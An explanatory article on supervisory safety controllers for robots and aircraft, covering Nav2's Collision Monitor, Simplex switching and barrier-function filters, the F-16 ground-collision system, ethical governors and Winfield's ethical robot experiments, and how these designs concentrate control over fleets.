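# Supervisory control of autonomous robots, and who ends up in control

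## What a robot supervisor does, and what it means to concentrate control

In supervisory control, a robot's own software, called the primary controller, normally decides what the robot does. A supervisor, which can be another program or a person, monitors that software and can restrict it, replace its commands or stop the robot. Engineers add supervisors because they often cannot prove that a primary controller is safe, especially when part of it has learned its behaviour from data. Because one supervisor can oversee many robots, the arrangement also determines who can command them and who can check on whoever commands them.

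### One decision in a warehouse

A wheeled robot carrying a bin down a warehouse aisle might run on Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects. Software enters the measurements in a costmap, a flat grid that marks each cell as free, occupied, unknown or penalized because an obstacle is near. A planner searches the grid for a path to the shelf where the bin belongs. To follow the path, a controller projects the robot's position a short way ahead at each update, computes a feasible velocity and sends it on towards the motors. According to Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, a robot that gets stuck can clear false obstacles from the grid, back up or spin on the spot, and if all that fails, it can message an operator by email or text.

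All of this together is the primary controller, which works most of the time. But if a worker steps out from behind a rack half a metre in front of the robot, there may not be time for the costmap to update and the controller to compute a new velocity.

Nav2 has a second program for that moment, the Collision Monitor, which sits between the controller and the motors. According to its reference page, *Collision Monitor Node*, it takes the scanner data directly, bypassing the costmap and the planner. The worked example in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* has two rectangles in front of the robot, one extending 60 centimetres and a smaller one extending 40. If four laser points fall inside the larger rectangle, the program cuts the robot's speed to 30 per cent. If four fall inside the smaller one, it stops the robot until the points disappear. Otherwise it passes the controller's command through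 unchanged. So the robot slows when the worker is half a metre away and stops if the gap keeps closing.

This small program has the three things a supervisor needs: a monitor (the scanner feed and the count of points), a rule for intervening (four points in a box) and an alternative action (brake). Research designs divide the job similarly but use other names. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, pairs an "advanced" controller with a "safe" one and adds a module that decides at fixed intervals which of the two should be in control. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes a simple safety controller that oversees the main controller and can veto its outputs through an arbiter.

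The supervisor needs something safe for the robot to do instead, and the options depend on the robot. A warehouse robot can brake, because it is nearly always safe when stationary, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on supervisors of this kind, gives circling as the equivalent for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. The fallback controller is the simple, well-tested program that performs such a manoeuvre, and its abilities determine how early the supervisor has to act. The tutorial's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. It has already left the safe set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the robot out of danger. A sound switching rule has to fire before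 the robot leaves that set.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that this design lets engineers verify the supervisor without verifying the primary controller beneath it. The primary controller can then grow more complex or change every week without anyone having to repeat the proof. But the proof depends on a mathematical model of the robot, and real machines deviate from their models. The Collision Monitor provides less assurance than such a proof, because it runs on an ordinary processor and its developers offer no hard real-time safety certification.

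### Five design choices

Two supervisors with the same three parts can give very different amounts of power to different people. The outcome depends on where the supervisor is located, what it is allowed to do, what happens when its link fails, who can overrule it and who holds the record.

The Collision Monitor runs on the robot as the last program before the motors. Nav2 requires this position because a later program could override the monitor's decision. A supervisor in a distant control room can observe a whole fleet at once, but it cannot intervene when it has no connection to a robot.

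A supervisor's weakest power is advice, which changes nothing unless the primary controller adopts it. An override is any act that replaces the primary controller's decision with the supervisor's. A veto is an override that can forbid an action but not command another. Stopping the robot goes further than a veto, and replacing the primary controller goes further still, because the supervisor's own commands then reach the motors. The powers of a person at a distance also vary widely. In remote assistance, the person answers a robot's question or suggests a course while the robot keeps steering itself. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot directly.

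Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident over Arizona in May 2016 in which two supervisors, a human instructor and a software system, had different powers over the same aircraft. The primary controller, a student pilot in an F-16, passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, but could only give advice, and the student was unconscious. The jet's automatic ground-collision system could take over the controls. It saved the student by rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

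A supervisor's link may be a radio connection to a control room or a cable to a sensor. By default, the Collision Monitor stops the robot if it gets no new data for two seconds. That is lenient, because a robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres in that time, five times the depth of the stop rectangle, without new data about the aisle. Nav2's sample settings range from five seconds down to 0.2 seconds for a laser scanner, and a setting of zero disables the protection. The designer of a remotely supervised vehicle has to choose whether a vehicle that loses its supervisor carries on alone or goes to a minimal risk condition, the stopped or parked state for a vehicle that cannot continue safely.

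Anyone with access to the robot's software can also toggle the Collision Monitor off while the robot runs. This is useful because a robot at its charging dock may have a wall inside its stop rectangle, and the monitor would then never let it leave. But a technician who finds the stops annoying can use the same switch. Hobbs and colleagues treat the ability to turn a supervisor off as a separate design property. They also distinguish "unlatched" supervisors, which return control as soon as the robot is back in the safe set, from "latched" ones, which keep control until a specified release condition is met.

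The Collision Monitor can publish a record of which zone triggered and what action followed, but only if the installer fills in a setting that is blank by default. Otherwise, an investigator who wants to know why the robot braked, or failed to, has to work it out from other data. In an audit, someone other than the operator reconstructs what a robot and its supervisor did and why, so whoever keeps the record has a large say in whether an audit can happen.

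### A person above the automation

Control engineers use "supervisory control" to mean one program supervising another, but in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the term means a person supervising a program. The human factors usage is due mostly to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is based on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

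*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop between sensors and motors. The broad sense also covers a computer with no feedback loop of its own that merely turns a person's orders into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary display. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system it is, because everything they see comes through the computer.

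They describe the supervisor's job as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who notices a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. The operator alone monitors the situation, applies a rule for intervening and takes the alternative action.

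One human supervisor can serve many low-level controllers, an arrangement that Sheridan and Hennessy call fanning out and regard as a proven principle of organisation. They conjecture that the supervisor is more likely to lose control through an inappropriate action as the span of control widens and orders pass through more levels, unless the subordinate controllers can interpret a global command to fit local conditions. The workshop did not test this conjecture, but it is plausible and gives a reason to leave some judgement to the robot even when there is a central supervisor.

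### Bainbridge's ironies

Intervening is the most troublesome step. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and automation has taken away the routine work that would have prepared the operator for them.

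Her argument starts with the loss of skill. Experienced operators bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. These skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the automation run may be a novice again. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than average.

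Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has not had that time and must act on very little information.

People cannot reliably supervise a robot by watching it continuously. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An automatic alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge calls checking them "an impossible task". People who only monitor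 a system also lose the skill and awareness they need to take it over, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem.

She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Otherwise, she recommends that operators regularly take hands-on control or train on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

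In the paper, Bainbridge argues from process plants and cockpits; she ran no experiment on robot operators. Even so, the paper has aged well. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persisted. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take her idea that a solution can enlarge the problem and apply it to their own profession and its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation.

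Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice in the course of normal work. Her paper does not extend this point to fleets, but a person responsible for one reliable robot may wait months for a problem, while a person responsible for five hundred may see several in a day. Pooling robots under one human supervisor could therefore maintain that person's skill. It would not improve their awareness, since they would start on each problem without knowing what the robot had been doing.

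### Three measures of concentration

Concentration of control is the degree to which few parties can command many robots, with broad powers and few independent checks. It consists of three separate quantities, so a single scale from "local" to "central" cannot fully describe it. Shneiderman (2020) made a similar argument about automation, where an influential ten-level scale ran from human control at one end to computer control at the other. He treated the two as separate, so that a system can have a high level of both.

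One way to concentrate control is to put more robots under each supervisor. Nav2 describes two fleet designs, simple robots under a smart central dispatcher and smart robots under a simple one, and doesn't favor either. The possible scale is very large. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, presents models for coordinating warehouse fleets, trained on data from hundreds of thousands of robots. The paper evaluates how well the models predict robot movements, so it shows how much fleet data one company holds, but not that one program commands all those robots. With many robots per supervisor, one correction can reach every robot quickly, but there is also a risk of common-cause failure, in which a fault in a shared component, service or software version disables many robots at once.

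The concentration of control also depends on what the supervisor can do, from giving advice to fully steering the robot, and on whether it can change the robot's software or switch off its other safeguards.

The last is the number of independent checks, meaning people or bodies that can overrule or audit the supervisor without its permission. A floor worker with an emergency-stop button and an outside inspector with access to the logs both count, but a second screen in the same control room does not. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement on his field, lists "centralization of management control and loss of worker control" among the forms of alienation that automation can bring, along with deskilling and the abandonment of responsibility.

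The number of robots per supervisor, the supervisor's powers over each robot, and the independent checks on the supervisor can change in different directions. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots and ten attendants, each in charge of 20. An attendant can drive any of those 20 by joystick and turn off its collision monitor, and nobody else sees a log. The owner then replaces all ten attendants with one remote operator, who can stop any of the 200 robots but cannot steer them. The workers' safety committee holds a log of every stop, and a shift leader on the floor can cancel a stop. The number of robots per supervisor has risen tenfold, the supervisor's powers over each robot have shrunk, and there are now two independent checks where there were none. One bad decision can now stop every robot in the building, but the supervisor can no longer drive a robot into a colleague. If a software update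 later lets the remote operator steer the robots by joystick, the operator's powers grow while the number of robots per supervisor stays at 200.

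## A simple safety controller that takes over from a learned one

Nav2's Collision Monitor brakes when enough laser points fall inside a rectangle, but it comes with no proof that the rectangle is large enough. In *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha set out the Simplex architecture, a design for supervisors that do come with a proof. He proposed keeping one part of the system simple and falling back on it when the complex part fails. He offered this as an alternative to building software in several different ways, because he questioned the common belief that doing so makes it robust.

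Engineers certify the fallback controller and the supervisor in advance and leave only the primary controller uncertified, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *S3A* (2012) lists early uses of the architecture in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their proposed design for robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

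### How the switch works

A Simplex supervisor has to distinguish admissible states from recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over there and keep the robot in recoverable states from then on. The recoverable states make up the safe set, which is smaller than the set of admissible states because a moving robot has inertia.

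The supervisor runs once per control cycle, which might last 50 milliseconds. It reads the robot's state and the primary controller's proposed command. It then predicts, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, what would happen if the robot carried out that command for one cycle and the fallback controller ran from then on. If any predicted state could break a limit, the supervisor switches to the fallback controller. A version of the test that needs less computation shrinks the safe set by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the cycle length. The supervisor then switches as soon as the robot leaves the smaller set.

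To find the safe set, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a number V(x) that keeps falling while the fallback controller is in charge. If V(x) starts below some value c, it stays below c, just as a marble released in a bowl can't roll higher than its starting point. For simple systems, V(x) is xᵀPx, where x is the list of numbers describing the robot's state and P is a fixed matrix, and the states with V(x) below c form an ellipsoid. Engineers pick c small enough that the ellipsoid stays clear of every safety limit and the controller never commands more than the motors can deliver within it.

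The proof of safety then has two steps. First, the robot starts in the safe set. Second, each cycle tests the proposed command. If the command passes, the fallback controller can still recover the robot afterwards. If it fails, the fallback controller takes over from a state that the previous cycle's test has already shown to be recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, and *S3A* extends the idea to a controller infected with malware.

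### A robot that has to stop in time

Suppose a delivery robot is driving straight at a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. The fallback controller brakes at a constant rate a, so the robot travels v²/(2a) before it stops. Every state with d above zero is admissible, but only those with d of at least v²/(2a) are in the safe set.

The supervisor also needs time to act. If t seconds pass between the sensor's measurement and the moment the brakes bite, the robot covers a further v·t. It therefore has to receive the order to stop when the distance falls to

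v·t + v²/(2a)

The v·t term is the safety margin described above, because v is the fastest rate at which the distance can shrink.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.56 metres to stop. A supervisor on the robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds has to start reacting when a hazard is 0.71 metres away, while one in a control room with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds has to start at 1.31 metres. If a worker steps out one metre ahead, the robot with the local supervisor stops with nearly 30 centimetres to spare, but the robot with the remote supervisor hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second. Fast hazards therefore need a supervisor on the robot, however good the people or programs in the control room are. The remote supervisor could avoid the collision only by having the robot slow down everywhere that a person might step out.

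The formula can also underestimate the required distance. It assumes that the robot holds its speed during the reaction time, but a faulty primary controller might be accelerating it. If the robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during the half-second delay, the required distance rises from 1.31 to 1.88 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the local supervisor has to act at 1.28 metres, so the wet floor adds almost as much to the required distance as moving the supervisor to the control room does.

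### What the proof takes for granted

Engineers have to assume that their model of the robot has realistic limits on braking, slip and disturbances, as the wet floor shows. They also have to assume that the sensors report the true state and that the supervisor and the fallback controller run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the safety guarantee holds only if both programs execute correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects the robot only from faults in the primary controller. If the supervisor and both controllers share a computer and it freezes, the guarantee no longer holds.

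One remedy, described in *S3A*, is to run the supervisor and the fallback controller on their own chip, separate from the processor that runs the primary controller. The supervisor also monitors how long the primary controller's tasks take, because malware may change a program's timing before it changes the machine's movement.

The proof also covers only the limits that the engineers wrote down. Limits on distance and speed are easy to write as a region of safe states, but such a region is harder to define when the supervisor judges by ethical rules or is a language model.

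### When the primary controller gets control back

If the supervisor returns control as soon as the robot re-enters the safe set, a faulty primary controller may push the robot straight out again. The supervisor in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) waits until V(x) has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value on the boundary of an inner ellipsoid, so the robot is well inside before the primary controller resumes.

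*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) addresses a slower form of the same problem, in which the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. The primary controller learned to drive to a goal by trial and error and does not change after training. The supervisor judges each action by its measured result, after the robot has carried it out. By then, a score that should fall as the robot makes progress may have risen. If the fallback controller lowers the score by less than each bad action raises it, the two controllers can alternate forever.

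The increase in the score caused by a bad action is called a debt. The supervisor returns control only after the fallback controller has lowered the score by more than the largest debt one bad action can cause. Suppose that debt is 3 points and the fallback controller must lower the score by at least 5. The score at takeover then falls by at least 2 points each full cycle, so a robot whose score starts at 100 or less needs at most 51 takeovers before it reaches the goal.

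In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with the debt rule and 18 times without it. In the two failed runs, the supervisor found no permitted way to continue and stopped the robot. The learned controller and the fallback controller each reached the goal in all 20 runs when used alone, so in these simulations the debt rule fixed a problem that supervision had caused.

The team also ran the supervisor on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor made a decision every 50 milliseconds, above a faster layer that adjusted the actuators a thousand times a second. It took over eight times and returned control under the debt rule each time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a system that failed in three takeovers out of ten would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 attempts. The formal guarantee also requires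 exact knowledge of the robot's state, while the real robot estimated its position from cameras. Heydari Shahna and colleagues therefore present the trials as a demonstration of the switching, not as a check that the theorem's conditions held.

### Correcting a command without replacing it

A switch takes all control away from the primary controller at once. Hobbs and colleagues contrast it with a filter, which intervenes gradually, changing the primary controller's command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

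Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Engineers describe the robot's motion as f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is how the state would change without a command, u is the command and g(x) is how strongly the command acts on the state. A command is acceptable if

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command, which is how fast the robot gains or loses safety. It is found by multiplying the robot's motion by the gradient ∇h(x), which points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The right side limits how fast the robot may lose safety. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the robot may approach the edge quickly when it is far away but may not cross it. If the proposed command fails the test, the filter computes the closest acceptable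 command, usually measured by squared difference.

Suppose a robot's command is its speed u towards a wall, and it must stay at least half a metre away. Then h is d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the wall, and h falls at the rate u. If α(h) is 1 × h per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ d − 0.5. If the primary controller commands 1.5 metres per second, the filter allows that speed until the robot is 2 metres from the wall. It allows 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, so the robot keeps slowing as it approaches the half-metre line. A switching supervisor with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds would not change the speed until 1.21 metres, and would then brake hard.

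A poor choice of α can make the filter command something the robot can't do. With 2 × h, the robot in the example keeps its full speed until 1.25 metres, but then it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared to stay within the limit, and its brakes can deliver only 2. Jäger and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of filters, along with the difficulty of finding a valid h for a complicated machine and of finishing the calculation on time. They also warn of chattering, in which small fluctuations near the edge turn the correction on and off and wear out the motors.

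Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback controller as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the robot into the post.

A filter takes less control from the primary controller than a switch does, because it changes only the unsafe part of a command. A switch is easier to audit because each takeover has a start and an end. A filter may make thousands of small corrections, and an investigator has to compare the proposed and executed commands to find them.

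### Safe sets that are too large or too small

The main objection to these designs is that a supervisor works only as well as its safe set and sensors allow. If the safe set includes states from which the fallback controller can't recover, the supervisor acts too late. If engineers make the set too small out of caution, the supervisor keeps interrupting the primary controller when it is operating safely.

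Jäger and colleagues encountered both problems with a wheeled robot that was built for city errands such as parcel delivery and had to stay within one metre of its planned path. Their fallback controller is a simple program that steers towards a point a little further along the path. Whether it can recover depends on the bend, because a robot that has drifted to the left has more trouble getting back when the path turns right. A single safe set for all bends is small because it has to exclude every state from which the controller would fail on any of them.

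The supervisor has two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger safe set and a faster one for the rest of the recovery. Each has a separate safe set for each narrow range of curvature, and computing these sets took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot combines only the sets for the bends just ahead. The safety check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. In simulation, the supervisor with both fallbacks let the primary controller stray 0.44 metres on average before a takeover, a few centimetres more than with either fallback alone (0.41 and 0.39 metres).

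The more important result concerns safe sets that are too large. The researchers reversed the primary controller's steering to imitate a fault. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, a supervisor that looked one cycle ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. With the same check, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres. When the supervisor looked five cycles ahead, the robot still broke the one-metre limit in every configuration. Ten cycles were enough with either fallback controller alone, but the robot broke the limit in three takeovers when the supervisor used both. The robot stayed within the limit in every configuration only when the supervisor looked 15 cycles, or three quarters of a second, ahead. Its largest deviation was then 0.68 metres.

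The proof held for a model of the robot without wheel slip or motor delay. The longer look-ahead made up for these omissions, but the researchers found its length by trial and say the next step is to include slip and delay in the proof. With a look-ahead of 12 cycles, the supervisor then oversaw a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Excluding false alarms at the start and finish, the supervisor took over about once per run, never for much longer than a second.

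### Obstacles that the primary controller misses

Even a perfect safe set doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't know there is an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which gives the supervisor its own obstacle detector. The detector groups laser measurements by simple geometry and has no learned parts. It is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The height needed for certain detection therefore increases with distance.

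This sets a speed limit. If k is 0.02 and b is 10 centimetres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle half a metre high once it is within 20 metres. By the stopping formula, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop in that distance from about 46 kilometres per hour, so the guarantee holds only up to that speed.

The team tested Perception Simplex in a driving simulator by making the primary controller miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs per set-up. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run without the supervisor and in none with it, although the supervised car stopped and didn't finish the route. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the unsupervised car finished all ten runs. The supervised car finished only one because the supervisor couldn't tell which lane the obstacle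 was in and kept braking, which would tempt an owner to disconnect it.

Synergistic Simplex lets the supervisor use the primary controller's lane detection. The supervisor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane. With this change, the car finished seven of ten runs and still hit nothing. In a different simulator, the team tried sending the obstacle's position back to the primary controller so that it could plan a way around. The car completed 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane.

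Safety standards normally forbid a supervisor to depend on unverified learned software. Bansal and colleagues allow it only where the function the supervisor borrows and the function it supervises don't depend on each other. They show that the original guarantee then still holds, because it covered only missed obstacles, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. If both functions fail together, the new design does worse than the old one. When each fault has a 50 per cent chance of passing to the next stage, the probability of unsafe behaviour is 62.5 per cent with the new design, 50 per cent with the old one and 75 per cent without a supervisor.

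The weak point is how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. In the test, both came from the same end-to-end network and used the same sensors, so one fault could plausibly corrupt both. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, which leaves out a pedestrian who steps into the road. They have a good answer to the criticism that the supervisor is too cautious, but their answer to the criticism that it is only as good as its sensors is mostly to leave sensor failure to other safeguards.

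### Twelve years on the F-16

The ground-collision system that saved the student pilot over Arizona has been in service since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces it to nearly three decades of research by the company, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. Here the primary controller is the human pilot. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map and flies the recovery itself when impact is imminent.

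Its developers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon stop trusting a supervisor that kept pulling them out of low passes. A NASA project manager recalls in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. The ranking addresses the objection that supervisors are too cautious, since it requires engineers to delay the takeover until a pilot in control would already have acted.

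According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot but also has a pilot override function. It can therefore take control of the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious. A conscious pilot can take control back, which is more power than most supervisors in this field leave with the person they supervise.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the software made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. This test record is far stronger evidence than eight takeovers can provide. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s.

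The Air Force counts a save only after its Safety Center has reviewed it, which can take up to three months, according to Asia Times. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The most recent figure, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, comes from a Lockheed Martin executive in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The pilots outnumber the aircraft because one jet had two seats. A count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and needless recoveries, so it can't give a success rate. Still, the pilots counted would very probably have died without the system. The US Navy has seen enough evidence to begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

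A digital supervisor could not command Taiwan's older F-16s because their flight controls were analogue, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a conversion. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out with no such supervisor to take over, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated radio calls from his wingman woke him.

A month later another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), the former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the crash on the lack of a ground collision avoidance system. He explained that the system takes its data from the jet's mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

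## An ethical layer tested on small humanoid robots

The F-16's ground-collision system guards against one hazard with one response. Some roboticists have built broader supervisors that predict how an action would affect people nearby and look for a better alternative. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield developed one at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and tested it on humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall. Their supervisor, which they call an Ethical Layer, could send a robot somewhere its primary controller had not chosen. This allowed the robot to protect someone in danger, but it also allowed the researchers to turn the robot against that person by changing a single line of code.

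### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a separate ethical supervisor came from military robotics. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that stops an autonomous weapon from attacking unless the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the program an ethical governor.

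The primary controller proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against constraints written in formal logic. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, the governor vetoes an attack that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. In the design by Arkin and colleagues, it then warns the operator about the possible violation and notifies the planning software, which can work out another plan.

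The governor can veto an attack and helps choose how to carry it out, but it cannot pick the target. According to *Practical Challenges*, once an attack has passed the constraints, the governor searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that are most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. Later papers tend to describe the governor as only a veto. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), for example, criticises it as a bottleneck that restricts attacks proposed by other software and cannot produce a lawful, effective one itself.

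The governor also depends on an accurate description of the scene. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the rules require telling soldiers from civilians, which is very hard even for people when soldiers don't wear uniforms. A supervisor with perfect rules would still approve an unlawful attack if its sensors and software mistook a civilian for a soldier.

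Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review after the action. He didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use the design, and he had not tested it on real robots.

### A robot that rescues other robots

Winfield's team built a supervisor that could start an action as well as forbid one. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used it with an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. A second e-puck stood in for a human. The arena had a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in software, and only the supervised robot could detect it.

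The core of the supervisor was a simulator the team called a consequence engine. Every half-second, it took the current positions of both robots and simulated about 30 possible moves for the supervised one, each ten seconds into the future. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could fit 300 seconds of simulated movement into each half-second. It modeled the other robot as moving in a straight line at its current speed.

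The team uses a simple example to explain the rule for choosing a move. A robot and a person are near a hole, and the robot has four options. The danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
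| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the supervisor selects the moves that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it sends the robot ahead and to the right, into a minor collision that keeps the person out of the hole.

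When the supervised e-puck was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When the other robot headed for the hole, the supervised one left its route and drove into the other's path, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and made it turn away. The rescue succeeded in every run with one robot in danger.

The team then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the supervised robot rescued at least one about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. The supervisor had no rule for choosing between two equal dangers, so the robot could waste time trying to reach both. In his blog post *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes one such run as "dithering". Many of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one of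 them first.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This is a good reason for engineers not to settle the question alone, but leaving the rule out was also a decision, and it left both robots to fall in some of the runs. On a commercial fleet, whoever wrote or omitted the rule would decide for every robot running the software.

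The consequence engine ran on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, and overhead cameras supplied the positions. The primary controller could operate normally without the engine, so if a robot of this design lost its connection, it could keep moving with no ethical supervision.

### How the Ethical Layer scores an action

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to two NAO humanoids. The blue robot had the Ethical Layer, and the red one represented a human. The arena had two marked places, A and B, and the researchers designated one as dangerous.

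About once a second, the software used the direction of the red robot's gaze to infer whether it was heading for A or B. It then listed up to five destinations for the blue robot: A, B and three points along the red robot's expected path. For each destination, the layer simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other. It gave each robot a safety score based on its predicted final position:

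q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the dangerous place. The score is 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 0.25 metres and 0.92 at 0.5 metres.

The layer then has to combine the two scores into a total for each destination. In the preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give this rule:

- If the human has given no order and the human's score is above 0.75, the total is the robot's score plus the human's score.
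- In all other cases, the total is the human's score alone.

A score of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres. If the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2, the layer overrides the primary controller and sends the robot to the destination with the best total. Otherwise it doesn't intervene. The published version also scores whether the robot obeys an order, but ignores that score when the human is in danger. This version overrides the controller only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2.

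Suppose the red robot is walking towards danger. If the blue robot goes elsewhere, the red robot's predicted score is 0.08. If the blue robot steps into its path and stops it a metre from the danger, the score is almost 1. The difference is far above 0.2, so the layer sends the blue robot to intercept.

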